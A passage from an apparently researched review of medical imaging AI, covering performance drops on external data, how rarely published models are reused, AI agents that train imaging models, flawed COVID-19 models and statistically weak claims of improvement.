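| Fall of 0.10 or more | 21 |

The external datasets were significantly smaller than the development datasets, so chance accounts for some of the individual changes. But chance should raise scores about as often as it lowers them, and only 16 of the 86 algorithms scored as well or better on the external data. Inflated internal scores may also explain part of the drop, since developers who try many versions of a model tend to publish the one that did best on their own data.

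Selection could bias the review in both directions. Yu, Mohajer and Eng acknowledge possible publication bias, and a team whose model failed badly elsewhere may never have published the result. They also advise caution about models that did better on external data, because those data may have overlapped with the training data or come from unrepresentative patients. Only three of the studies collected any data prospectively, by enrolling new patients as they arrived.

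None of the study characteristics the review examined was associated with the size of the fall. A hospital therefore can't tell from a paper whether the model will lose 0.01 or 0.15, and has to test the model to find out.

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a smaller and more recent review, also found that all six models it covered, from 2022 to 2025, did somewhat worse on external data. The largest falls were often in specificity, which means more false alarms.

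### How many papers include an external evaluation

The most frequently quoted figure is old. Kim, Jang, Park and colleagues (2019) reviewed 516 studies of diagnostic imaging AI published between January and mid-August 2018, and only 31 (6%) had an external evaluation. According to Ridley, in *Most radiology AI studies lack proper validation*, none of those 31 had all three of the other features the reviewers looked for: data from several institutions, prospective collection, and a cohort design, which takes patients as they come instead of assembling separate groups of ill and healthy people.

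In newer reviews, the share of studies with an external evaluation ranges from 3% to 76%, depending largely on which papers the review collects. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* found external evaluations in 2 of 61 studies. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found them in 40 of 213 (18.8%), but most of those 40 used another public benchmark, sometimes a different year's edition of the same one, instead of scans from a different hospital. The review of neurosurgical datasets found a similar share, 22.6%, and *Artificial intelligence in spine care* reports 53%.

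At the high end, Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, found external evaluations in 69 of 91 studies from 2025 (75.8%). However, their search returned only papers that matched at least one of the terms "bias", "external validation", "generalizability", "reproducibility" and "data leakage", so it was more likely to find papers with an external evaluation. Only 28 of the 91 studies reported calibration. In the rest, a doctor couldn't tell whether about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% had the predicted outcome.

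External evaluation has probably become more common since 2018, but the reviews selected studies too differently to show by how much. Developers do most of these evaluations themselves, and independent groups rarely repeat them.

### An American model on Australian mammograms

Condon, Trinh and colleagues (2024) independently tested a mammography model that researchers at New York University (NYU) had released with its weights. They used images from South Australia's public screening programme. The test set included 959 women, of whom 425 had cancer, 44 had benign lesions and 490 had no malignancy.

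The model has two versions. One reads only the four standard mammogram images, and the other also reads maps of suspicious areas drawn by a second network. Condon and colleagues first tested both versions unchanged. They then trained the same designs from scratch on Australian images, and finally tried transfer learning, in which training starts from the released weights and continues on local images.

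| Version tested | AUROC, images only | AUROC, with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Original, on New York images | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Original, on Australian images | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Trained from scratch in Australia | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Original weights, retrained in Australia | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Retraining recovered nearly all the accuracy that the images-only version had lost. It raised the version with maps from 0.84 to 0.86, a gain within the margin of error. The released weights also helped the images-only version, since the same design reached only 0.66 without them.

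The version with maps relied on weights from New York even when it was trained "from scratch", so its score of 0.86 either way doesn't show that the weights were unnecessary. According to the model's card in RSNA's ATLAS, *NYU Breast Cancer Screening Classifier (NYU1/NYU2) retrained on BreastScreen SA data*, the Australian team never retrained the network that draws the maps, because it had no local outlines of lesions.

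Retraining brought the model close to its published accuracy, but according to the card, its specificity was still below typical clinical standards and it wasn't suitable for reading mammograms on its own in this population.

Another Australian test had similar results. *Evaluating Recalibrating AI Models for Breast Cancer Diagnosis in a New Context* tests four existing models, three of which were trained on New York images from two manufacturers' machines. The Australian images came from the machines of at least six manufacturers. Transfer learning improved all four models and raised the AUROC of one, GMIC, from 0.824 to 0.883.

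Local retraining sometimes needs only a few hundred images. *A Multi-site Study of a Breast Density Deep Learning Model* (2020) adapted a model to a newer type of mammogram, which a computer synthesises from a 3D examination. Adapting it with 500 images from the second of two sites raised agreement on breast density there from 0.72 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the first site, adaptation made practically no difference (0.71 and 0.72).

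A retrained model is, strictly speaking, a new model, so the evidence in the original paper no longer applies directly, and the hospital has to test the model on local patients whom it kept out of the retraining. Retraining also requires labelled local images, someone who can run the training, and the original weights, which most deep learning papers don't release.

### Does a lower score make a model unusable?

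Many published models work nearly as well outside their home hospitals, so these falls alone don't explain why models are rarely used. Performance changed by less than 0.05 for nearly half of the algorithms that Yu, Mohajer and Eng reviewed. A Thai model in *Deep Learning-Based Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (2025) still had an AUROC of 0.937 on 761 images from a different hospital network, though that is a small test.

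A model's accuracy at a new hospital depends on its starting accuracy as well as the size of the drop. The New York model with maps scored 0.05 lower in Australia, but still slightly higher than the images-only version had scored in New York. A hospital needs to know whether the model, at its local accuracy, improves on what the staff do now, and the size of the drop alone doesn't show that.

The average may also hide a group of patients for whom the model works well. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) proposes scoring how closely each outside patient resembles those in the development data. In its tests across several hospitals, prediction error was higher for less similar patients. This analysis may support using a model for patients who resemble the original group, even when an ordinary external evaluation would suggest rejecting it.

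Some serious failures come from the threshold, the score above which the hospital treats a result as positive. Suppose ill patients score around 0.6 at the training hospital and healthy ones around 0.4, so the developers set the threshold at 0.5. If another hospital's scanner lowers every score by 0.2, the model still ranks the ill patients above the healthy ones but flags nobody.

With the threshold from the NIH data, Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network detected 42.4% of cases of pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) at the training hospital but only 0.8% at Stanford, or one case out of 121. Its AUROC for edema at Stanford was still 0.83, meaning that it ranked most patients with edema above those without it. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting thresholds on a local sample before use. For breast screening, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) give similar advice in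 *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* and add that hospitals should keep monitoring the model afterwards.

Resetting a threshold takes much less work than retraining, but a hospital still needs enough ill patients to measure sensitivity. With 100 ill patients, it can measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about 6 percentage points. A screening programme with a prevalence of 1% would have to examine about 10,000 people to find that many, although it can usually take known cases from its archive instead.

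Changing the threshold can't fix a model that ranks patients poorly. Akhtar and colleagues trained a tuberculosis classifier that scored an AUROC of 0.999 on held-out images from its own dataset and 0.629 on each of two external datasets. Removing possible duplicates across datasets narrowed the gap but didn't close it. At an AUROC of 0.629, any threshold that catches most cases will also flag a large share of healthy people, so a hospital would be right not to use this model even if it were easy to install.

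If an external evaluation reports only sensitivity and specificity at the original threshold, readers can't tell these two kinds of failure apart. They might reject the edema model, which needed a new threshold, for the same reason they reject the tuberculosis model, which was close to useless on the external images.

### What foundation models change

A foundation model is a large network trained on a very big collection of images, often without hand-drawn labels. Others can then adapt it to many tasks. Developers hope such varied training will make accuracy hold up better at new hospitals. Results from 2026 suggest that it does, but that it doesn't close the gap.

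In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET volumes. They then fine-tuned the models to outline structures in one dataset and tested them on another, using seven pairs of datasets. The convolutional model's average Dice score fell from 0.844 to 0.749, so it kept 88.8% of its accuracy. A network trained from scratch kept 87.4% but scored only 0.704 on the outside data. The foundation model was therefore more accurate on both the original and the outside data, but lost nearly as large a share of its accuracy between them. Harsy and colleagues also sent the models to outside partners, who trained and tested them on their own data. Pretraining helped there too, most when the partner had few labelled scans.

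Models that learn from scans paired with radiologists' reports can look for a finding that a user types in, with no further training. Durugöl, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions*, list the scores of many such models on chest CTs from their training source and from an external hospital. These are five of them:

| Model | AUROC, training source | AUROC, external hospital |
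|---|---|---|
| CT-CLIP | 0.731 | 0.629 |
| COLIPRI | 0.785 | 0.730 |
| GLINT-CT | 0.850 | 0.789 |
| Spectrum | 0.856 | 0.727 |
| STAT | 0.877 | 0.828 |

The earlier models' scores fell by between 0.055 and 0.129 at the external hospital. The score of STAT, Durugöl and colleagues' own model, fell by 0.049, and it was still higher there than several earlier models' scores at the training hospital. These drops are approximate because the two test sets cover slightly different findings. The models' ranking also changed, with Spectrum scoring far above COLIPRI on scans from the training hospital but slightly below it on the external scans.

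The source of the labels may be one reason. Durugöl and colleagues trained the same small output layer with the benchmark's own labels instead of findings extracted from reports. This version scored higher than the report-trained one on the familiar scans (0.888) but lower at the external hospital (0.817), so a researcher who compared them only on familiar scans would choose the one that scored lower externally.

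Local data still makes a large difference. *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HoloCT, a model trained on 195,921 CT scans. When it screened external datasets for nine types of lesion without further training, its macro-F1 was 0.397. After fine-tuning on scans from those datasets, it reached 0.859, compared with 0.767 for specialised networks trained on the same data. In mammography, *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* cites an AUROC of 0.83 on Vietnamese images for Mammo-FM, which was trained on 821,326 American mammograms and had no local training. That is close to the much older New York model's score in Australia, though the two test sets aren't comparable.

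Foundation models also bring two new problems for external evaluation. One is that accuracy can depend on how the request is worded. Akhtar and colleagues tried five ways of describing tuberculosis and its absence, and changing the wording altered the AUROC in 21 of 48 comparisons. A hospital that uses a different description from the paper's is therefore in effect running a different classifier.

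When a model is trained on nearly everything public, its training data may also include the test images. One of the models that Akhtar and colleagues tested, CheXficient, had trained on the Vietnamese dataset they used, so its score on that dataset isn't an external result. STAT's image encoder had likewise trained on the abdominal CTs that Durugöl and colleagues later used to test it, though not on the accompanying reports. As these training collections grow, a hospital's own unpublished scans may become the only test images certain to be new to the model.

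## How often other researchers use a published model

The Australian team that tested New York University's mammography model published its results, so anyone can find that case of reuse. If a hospital runs the same model on its own scans and doesn't report it, nobody else will know. Researchers therefore estimate reuse from indirect signs: external evaluations, citations, downloads and copies of code.

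### What each count misses

An external evaluation published by outsiders is the most convincing sign that other researchers have used a model, because they had to run it or calculate its formula for real patients. But counting these evaluations leaves out everyone who used a model without publishing a test of it, which may be common. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, found 56 prediction models of all kinds that clinics had put into practice. Only 27% had an external evaluation, so a search for external evaluations would have missed most of them.

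Citation counts overstate how often other researchers use a model. Authors also cite models as background, as methods to outperform or as items in a long list, and they cite their own work.

Download counts can overstate or understate use. *The text2term tool to map free-text descriptions of biomedical terms to ontologies* (2024) reports that its program, which is outside imaging, had 17,025 downloads from PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, but only 829 installations through pip, the standard installer. Automatic copying probably accounts for much of the difference.

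Similar traffic seems to affect deepbrainseg, a package that segments brain scans. According to pepy.tech, a site that tracks PyPI, it has had 112,400 downloads. In one recent quarter it had about 1,300, spread almost evenly across old versions, with 215 for version 0.2.1 and between 131 and 170 for each of seven earlier ones. Someone who installs a package normally gets the newest version, so machines probably made most of these downloads. However, a single download can serve a whole institution.

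A few popular models also attract most of the downloads. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models of every kind on Hugging Face in October 2022. The 32,111 that had a model card, a page describing the model, drew 90.5% of the downloads. Good descriptions may attract users, or developers may document popular models more carefully. To test whether descriptions attract users, the team wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no description and compared them with 92 similar models. Weekly downloads rose moderately over the next three weeks. This is some evidence that documentation attracts interest, but not that anyone used the models after downloading them.

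GitHub, where many developers share code, lets people copy a repository into their own account. Some do this to adapt the model and others just to bookmark it. The number of copies also doesn't include people who only download the files.

### What happened to 98 studies

Hameed and colleagues made the most careful attempt so far to measure reuse, and found six external evaluations among 4,224 citations. They searched three leading journals (*Radiology*, *Investigative Radiology* and *European Radiology*) by hand for regression models published from 2013 to 2015 that combined several variables and were said to have potential clinical use. They found 98 studies describing 145 models; 73 of the studies were about predicting patient outcomes and 25 were about diagnosis. The team then checked the papers that had cited each study up to August 2022, at least six and a half years after each model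 was published.

The median study had 28 citations, and 559 of the total were self-citations. These are the six evaluations:

| Model | Who evaluated it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney cancer risk score | Its developers | Tested it on patients from another institution |
| Clinical signs that predict an abnormal head CT | Outsiders | Tested it on 5,296 cases and built a second model |
| Survival after internal radiation treatment of liver metastases | Outsiders | Tested it on patients who had heat treatment instead, then built a new model |
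| Complications after freezing kidney tumours | Outsiders | Tested it on 201 patients from another institution |
| Bowel injury after a blow to the abdomen | Outsiders | Found it better than other scores |
| The same bowel injury model | Another outside group | Added the results of a repeat CT |

Outside researchers therefore published tests of models from only four of the 98 studies. One of the four, the head CT model, uses clinical signs rather than images to predict what a scan will show. Hameed and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high in three of the evaluations and unclear in the other three, and they called the use of heat-treated patients illogical.

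Missing information was one obstacle. Only 20 of the 98 studies (20%) printed the model's equation or a nomogram. Of the 55 studies with models other than survival models, only two gave the intercept, the constant needed to calculate a patient's actual risk. (The share that Lee and colleagues found for 2022 was much higher, partly because their standard was looser.)

However, publishing an equation did not guarantee reuse. Matching up the review's lists of studies shows that three of the 20 studies with an equation or nomogram later had an external evaluation, compared with two of the 78 without. These numbers are tiny, but 17 models or sets of models that outsiders could have calculated had no published external evaluation.

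In the same lists, only 15 of the 98 studies included any evaluation of their own model, usually on data from the same hospital. All five studies whose models were later evaluated externally were among those 15, a stronger pattern that Hameed and colleagues don't discuss. Other researchers may have preferred models that already had some supporting evidence, or careful developers may have produced scores that were easier to apply.

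The review covers regression models in three journals, so it doesn't measure the rate of reuse for deep networks or engineering papers. It counts only published reuse. The reviewers screened citing papers by their abstracts and could have missed some evaluations, since three of the six they found didn't use the words "validation" or "evaluation" in the title or abstract. Even if they missed as many as they found, about nine in ten studies would still have had no published evaluation.

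Hameed and colleagues go further and suggest that most of the models never entered clinical practice, because proof of a model's real-world usefulness must be published before anyone implements it. Saelmans and colleagues' figure of 27% casts doubt on this reason, since clinics evidently use some models without an external evaluation.

### Deep learning has no equivalent count

Nobody appears to have tracked a set of published deep learning models for imaging in the same way. This is a serious gap, since most people now use "imaging AI" to mean deep networks. Their rate of reuse could be lower, because few papers release the weights, or higher, because a researcher can run a released network on an existing archive without measuring any variables by hand.

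The closest available evidence comes from a very small sample. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Biases in Predictive Models for Cancer Diagnosis* (Smiley, Reategui-Rivera et al., 2025) reviewed every eligible AI study of cancer diagnosis published in one journal, *JCO Clinical Cancer Informatics*, up to July 2024. The nine studies had 128 citations in total. Other teams had reused the models from two of them, an ovarian cancer model in three later studies and an image model for urinary tract cancer in one. All of these later studies supported the original results.

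Two out of nine is a higher proportion than Hameed and colleagues found, but nine models are far too few to give a useful rate. Only three of the nine clearly used images, and five of the papers appeared in 2023 or 2024, so other researchers had little time to try those models. Papers that reported more accurate models were not cited more often, though only a very strong link would show up in nine papers.

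### TotalSegmentator and other exceptions

A few deep networks, such as TotalSegmentator, do have many users. University Hospital Basel (2025) reported in *Best article in "Radiology"* that people had installed the CT and MRI versions more than 500,000 times since August 2022 and were using them more than 200,000 times a day. The paper on the CT version had over 1,500 citations.

These figures are only a rough guide to how many researchers use TotalSegmentator. An earlier trade-press report, HospiMedica's *AI Model Automatically Segments MRI Images*, credited the CT version with 300,000 "users", but if that figure came from a similar count, it measured installations rather than people. A researcher who rebuilds a computer setup every week can account for dozens of installations, while a single installation on the US National Institutes of Health computing cluster, where the program is available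 to everyone, can serve many laboratories (*TotalSegmentator on Biowulf*). Daily use can also be concentrated in a few large projects. *Annotating anatomy and pathology in the National Lung Screening Trial computed tomography* (2026) describes running TotalSegmentator on 203,087 CT series from a single trial, about as many as the hospital reports for one day of use worldwide.

Named projects are better evidence than any of these totals. Besides the lung screening work, researchers have used TotalSegmentator's outlines to look for muscle loss, osteoporosis and enlarged organs on scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. PyPI Stats' *body-organ-analysis* lists a package that combines TotalSegmentator with another model for measuring body composition, so people who use the package also use TotalSegmentator, perhaps without citing it. *mAIstro* (2025) presents a system of AI agents for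 image analysis, one of which has TotalSegmentator as a ready-made tool. Häntze and Xu (2025), in *Segmenting Whole-Body MRI and CT for Multiorgan Anatomic Structure Delineation*, reused TotalSegmentator's public training scans, but not its weights, to help build a new model.

Outsiders have even rewritten the software around the network while keeping its weights, which suggests that some people run the model at scale. *FlashSegmentator* (Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) sped up one such rewrite further. On a data-centre graphics card, the original software processed 53 scans an hour and the new version 1,810, so 203,087 scans would take one card less than five days instead of about five months. The two versions' average Dice scores agreed to within 0.01 for all 117 structures in the current model. The estimated cost of processing 10,000 scans on rented computers fell from $997 to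 $29.

Ease of use is the usual explanation for TotalSegmentator's success, and it surely helps, though the program also has technical problems. It runs on Linux, Mac and Windows, with or without a graphics card, and one command covers many tasks. University Hospital Basel also offers an online version. In Yamagishi and colleagues' tests, however, the original software failed on 16 of the 89 scans in its own public test set because the file headers described the scans' orientation slightly inaccurately. In 2025 and 2026, users of 3D Slicer, a free image viewer that can run TotalSegmentator, posted on its forum about failed installations, frozen computers and problems activating a licence.

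People put up with these problems because the outlines have so many uses. Generality may therefore matter more than convenience, although the two are hard to separate when the best-known example has both. The developers have also kept updating the program. The lung screening project used version 1.5.6, and Yamagishi and colleagues compared theirs with version 2.18.0.

### Why groups build their own

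Hameed and colleagues found that most researchers who cited an existing model for their own modelling work built a new one from scratch. One group built a new model to predict from PET/CT whether breast cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, although nobody had evaluated an existing model for the same question. Another group published a lung cancer model and later built a second with extra variables, without evaluating the first. More than 60 models now predict breast cancer outcomes. There is duplication among deep networks too. More than half of the 30 models that Nürnberg and colleagues packaged share at least one output with another model on the platform.

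Some groups may not know that a suitable model exists. Vrettos and colleagues built their catalogue partly because papers and code were scattered across medical and computing venues. But the stronger reason is probably that building a new model takes little more work than reusing one and brings researchers more credit.

Suppose a hospital wants to outline kidney tumours and finds a published model that does so. To check whether the model works locally, a radiologist has to outline tumours on many local scans. The hospital can then use most of those outlines to train its own model, which mainly takes computing time with a program such as nnU-Net. Outlining the tumours takes the most effort, and the hospital has to do some of it either way. The new model will suit the local scanners, and the team can publish it as an invention. It is harder to publish a paper reporting that somebody else's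 model works slightly less well in another city.

Hameed and colleagues didn't survey anyone, but they suspect that authors see new models as easier to publish. They describe a reader who wrote to a journal to ask why the developers of a model for pulmonary hypertension hadn't evaluated it. The developers agreed that it needed testing in many more patients before use, but didn't say they planned to do this.

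Checking other researchers' claims can also antagonize them. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) examines whether new methods outperform older ones, as their papers claim. It keeps its dataset private because the details could harm individual authors' reputations.

Rebuilding makes sense for each group but is wasteful for the field, especially when datasets are small. The median study in Hameed and colleagues' review had 98 patients. A second team with another 98 could draw on both sets of patients by keeping the first model's formula and adjusting its weightings. Starting again discards what the first team learned and produces another untested model. Only two of the six external evaluations tried to recalibrate the original model.

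### Papers that offer a method

Many authors would say they never meant anyone to use their weights. A paper about a new network design or training technique needs a trained model to demonstrate the idea, and other researchers who want to use the idea will train a model on their own scans. Judged by the use of its method, nnU-Net is one of the field's great successes. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) puts its citations at over 5,000. A team that trains nnU-Net on new data is using the method as intended, without reusing any published model.

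Some imaging papers offer a method rather than a tool, which is a good objection to any statistic that counts every paper with a neural network as a failed product. It should lower the number of models that anyone expects to see in use, perhaps by a lot, but nobody seems to have counted how many papers are of each kind. The objection doesn't apply to the models that Hameed and colleagues traced, because their review included only models with a claimed clinical use. They also anticipate the defence that some studies only look for variables associated with an outcome, and reply that there is little point in finding predictors if clinical use isn't the eventual aim. That seems too strict, since a predictor can teach researchers something about a disease, but the defence doesn't apply to a paper that claims clinical usefulness.

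Many researchers also adapt the weights of a foundation model to a new task, which falls between borrowing a method and running a finished model. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) maps 705 studies of such adaptation, of which 173 had a confirmed independent external evaluation. Released weights are therefore widely used as a starting point, even if few people run the average specialised model unchanged.

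### AI agents that build imaging models

Training a new model may soon require very little human work. AI agents can already install existing models, and some can also prepare the data, choose a method, write the code and train a network.

In late 2025, agent systems still performed poorly on tasks from medical imaging competitions. Kenia and colleagues gave three systems 20 of these tasks, with 24 hours and a powerful graphics card for each. They ranked the results against up to ten of the best human entries, on a scale where 100% means level with the winner and 0% means below all of those entries. The systems averaged 4.5%, 9.1% and 12.2%, and most individual results scored 0%.

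Many of the models were useless even without comparing them to competition winners. In the main test, where the systems ran on GPT-5, the best Dice score for outlining stroke damage was 0.04, compared with 0.79 for the human reference. Changing the language model helped on some tasks. With Claude, one system scored 0.65 on stroke damage, and with Gemini, another raised its average precision on diseased teeth from 0.09 to 0.20, but these results still ranked at only 25% and 8%. Giving the agents three days instead of one made little difference on most of the tasks tried. In a separate test on older competitions, the agents received the winners' reports and still couldn't match the winners' results, so not knowing the right method wasn't the only problem. The agents often overlooked nnU-Net, almost never used outside data, and typically left 80 to 90% of the graphics card's memory unused.

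Seven months later the results were much better. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development*, present AMID, in which several agents try different approaches in parallel and a separate reviewer checks each result before it counts. AMID had the same 24 hours and a less powerful card, and it produced a valid result on all 20 tasks. These five give an idea of the range:

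| Task and measure | Best agent in the main 2025 test | AMID | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased teeth on X-rays (average precision) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Cells under the microscope (F1) | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Stroke damage on MRI (Dice) | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Tumours on MRI, first PANTHER task (Dice) | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Ultrasound enhancement (local correlation) | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.91 |

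AMID matched or beat the human reference on four of the 20 tasks. The comparison is approximate because the human scores come from hidden test sets, while AMID was trained and tested on splits of the public data. AMID therefore had less training data than the human teams.

Part of the progress came from a better language model. The 2025 systems had mainly used GPT-5, and AMID used GPT-5.5. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues ran the older systems with GPT-5.5 on a task of outlining tissue types, the systems' Dice scores rose from zero or failure to between 0.39 and 0.52, not far below AMID's 0.56. On the dental task, their scores stayed at 0.08 or lower. AMID's way of organising the work was therefore decisive on the dental task but mattered much less on the tissue task. Newer language models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

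If this continues, a hospital with labelled scans could ask an agent for a model and have one the next day. It wouldn't have to search for weights, guess how somebody else preprocessed their data or accept lower accuracy on its own scanners. Hospitals would then have little reason to download a specialised model from a paper, and the low rate of reuse would matter less.

But AMID's solutions are evidence that released weights are valuable. For the cell task, it fine-tuned Cellpose-SAM, an existing model that outlines cells. For tissue types, it used UNI and Phikon-v2, two networks that other groups had pre-trained on pathology slides, and for cell nuclei it used the published models CellViT and PathoSAM. It doesn't always need someone else's weights, since it trained networks in the style of nnU-Net for stroke. But when it plans its work, it downgrades or excludes methods whose code or weights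 it can't get. An agent like this could become a heavy user of published models if their developers release them.

The competitions also supplied labelled images, which most hospitals don't have. An agent can't replace the radiologist who decides where a tumour ends, but a released model can draw a first outline for the radiologist to correct. Wasserthal and colleagues used this approach when they built TotalSegmentator.

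It is also harder to gather evidence about a model that only one hospital uses. That hospital has to discover the model's failures itself, usually with fewer patients, whereas hospitals that share a model can learn from a failure at any one of them. AI agents will probably reduce demand for narrow, finished models and increase it for general ones that they can adapt. They would also make it very easy to produce the kind of model that Hameed and colleagues complain about, built for one dataset and never tested anywhere else.

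## Whether the unused models were fit for clinical use

Patients miss out when an imaging model goes unused only if the model would have helped them. People who complain about unused models generally assume that they would have. Hospitals are right to ignore a model that is wrong too often or predicts something no doctor needs to know.

Published models could go unused for two reasons. Many may be good, but missing weights, failed installations and undocumented preprocessing keep them from the people who would benefit. Or most may not be good enough to use. If practical obstacles are the main cause, anyone who examines a batch of unused models should find many sound ones, and use should rise as installation gets easier. If poor quality is the main cause, most of the unused models should have serious faults, easier installation should change little, and the few models that hospitals do use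 should be clearly better than the rest.

### The COVID-19 models

The COVID-19 pandemic is a useful test because hospitals badly wanted faster diagnosis in 2020, so a lack of demand does not explain why models went unused. Researchers offered hundreds of models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and CT scans or predict how ill a patient would become. A team led by the University of Cambridge reviewed the papers and preprints that appeared between 1 January and 3 October of that year.

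| Stage of the review | Papers |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 2,212 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 2,150 |
| Relevant title or abstract | 415 |
| Relevant full text | 320 |
| Methods described well enough to examine | 62 |
| Models with potential for clinical use | 0 |

The finding that none of the models was fit for clinical use applies to the 62 papers that the reviewers examined in detail. They had excluded 258 others because the descriptions lacked detail. Of the 215 deep learning papers they excluded, 132 did not explain how the developers chose the final model and 125 did not describe the preprocessing properly. The reviewers stressed that excluding a paper was not a judgment on its model. There may have been a good model among the 258, but nobody could have rebuilt it from the paper. The university's announcement nevertheless applied the finding to "more than 300" models.

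The best-known fault was the use of young children as comparison patients. Sixteen of the 62 papers used a public collection of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were mostly adults. Michael Roberts, the review's first author, said in the University of Cambridge announcement that the only useful thing such a model could do was tell children from adults.

Other faults came from what the reviewers called Frankenstein datasets, which were made by combining existing collections and released under a new name. The same X-ray could therefore appear in both the training and the test data. One team reported an external evaluation without realising that the "external" dataset contained both of the collections it had trained on. Anyone could upload images to many of the public collections, so it was uncertain whether the patients labelled as having COVID-19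 had it. The reviewers also cited an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from the X-rays and a program could still identify which of two public collections an image came from, with an AUROC between 0.92 and almost 1.

The reviewers rated the studies with PROBAST, a standard tool for assessing bias in a study's choice of patients, predictors, outcomes and analysis. They found a high risk of bias in at least one of these areas in 55 of the 62 papers, and an unclear risk in the other seven. Only 13 papers included any external evaluation, and one of those tested its model on its own training data.

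A high risk of bias means that the study's design could have inflated its results, but it does not prove that the model fails. The reviewers did not run the models. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* comes closer to a direct test, because its team built models the same way recent studies had. These models did poorly on outside images and owed most of their performance to shortcuts. Some of the same shortcuts also worked on outside images, so a bad model could have passed an external evaluation.

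The models were also hard to run, since only 13 of the 62 papers came with code and only seven of those included weights. Packaging all 62 models in containers would have made them easier for hospitals to run, but it would not have made models that tell children from adults fit for clinical use.

These models were probably worse than average, because the disease was new, datasets were small, everyone was in a hurry, and most of the manuscripts had not been peer reviewed. Similar faults also occur in ordinary times. *Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) describes chest X-ray collections in which some patients with a collapsed lung have already been treated with a chest drain. A model can score well on these images by detecting the drain, which patients who still need a diagnosis don't have.

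### Gains smaller than the noise

A sound model may not be worth adopting if it is no better than the one already available to a hospital. Varoquaux and Cheplygina looked for real improvements in eight medical imaging contests on Kaggle. Kaggle scores each entry on two test sets, a public one whose results entrants see during the contest and a private one that decides the winner. The spread across entries of the difference between the two scores gives a rough measure of how noisy the scoring is. Varoquaux and Cheplygina compared this noise with the winner's lead over an entry at the edge of the top 10%.

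In five contests, the noise was larger than the winner's lead. In a sixth, on outlining collapsed lungs, scores dropped between the public and private sets by more than the winner's lead, which suggests that entrants had tuned their models to the public set. The winner was substantially better only in the contests on COVID-19 abnormalities and outlining nerves. In the other six, a hospital would probably have done about as well with the lower-ranked entry, though the winning models may all have been good.

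Journal and conference papers have the same problem, but they usually lack a private test set that would reveal it. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* covers 347 papers on classification or segmentation from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image analysis. More than 80% claimed to outperform rival methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers supported this with a statistical test. The median lead over the next-best method was 0.01 in accuracy for classification and 0.01 in Dice score for segmentation. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

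Suppose a new classifier gets 400 of 500 images right and its rival gets 395. Only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If both are right on 335 images, the new model alone is right on 65 and the rival alone on 60. Another sample of patients could easily reverse the new model's lead, and under the team's method there is about a 33% chance that the rival is really as good or better. If both are right on 390 images, the new model alone is right on 10 and the rival alone on 5, and the chance falls to about 11%.

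For segmentation, the team used the average Dice scores and a standard formula for paired measurements:

t = √n × (Dice of new model − Dice of rival) / √(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)

Here n is the number of test images, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two models' scores, and r is the correlation between them. A larger t means a smaller chance that the lower-scoring model is as good. With 62 images, a lead of 0.01, standard deviations of 0.15 and a correlation of 0.67, that chance is about 26%, and with 620 images it would be about 2%.

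Enough information was available to do the calculation for 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers:

| Chance that the rival is as good or better | Classification papers | Segmentation papers |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Above 30% | 58% | 25% |

Papers rarely report how much two models agree, so the team had to assume typical values from other experiments. The conclusions held when it tried higher and lower values. The chance that a claim is false cannot exceed 50%, because the new method performed better in the reported test. Even a claim with a 40% chance of being false is therefore more likely true than not. The team suspects that unreliable claims slow clinical adoption, but it did not measure adoption.

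The finding does help explain why readers ignore so many papers. If twenty papers each claim the best result and many of those claims could be luck, it makes sense to keep using an established program. *nnU-Net Revisited* found that several new architectures were no better than a well-configured older one, which would encourage the same caution.

High reported accuracy can also be a poor guide to whether a model is fit for clinical use. Varoquaux and Cheplygina combined 478 studies on diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and found that those with more patients tended to report lower accuracy. This matters most for predicting whether a patient with mild symptoms will get worse, which is the question doctors care about. Larger studies are closer to real practice, so the highest accuracies tend to come from the studies least like it. Later studies did show some progress, with better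 results than earlier ones on large samples.

### Nine of 92 models for bone metastases

A more recent review, *Artificial Intelligence in bone Metastases* (van der Linden, Vavliakis and colleagues, 2025), assessed 92 studies of AI for cancer that has spread to the bones and judged nine models fit for clinical use. Six of the nine predict survival. The other three read images, and came from a total of 37 imaging studies.

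To pass, a paper had to report at least 70% of the items on a checklist, which was CLAIM for imaging studies and TRIPOD for the others. The model also needed at least 10 of the 16 points on the Utility of Prediction Model (UPM) score. These are the most a model can earn for each feature:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| More than 500 patients | 2 |
| Patients from more than two institutions | 2 |
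| Prospective data | 2 |
| AUROC above 0.80 in the original study | 2 |
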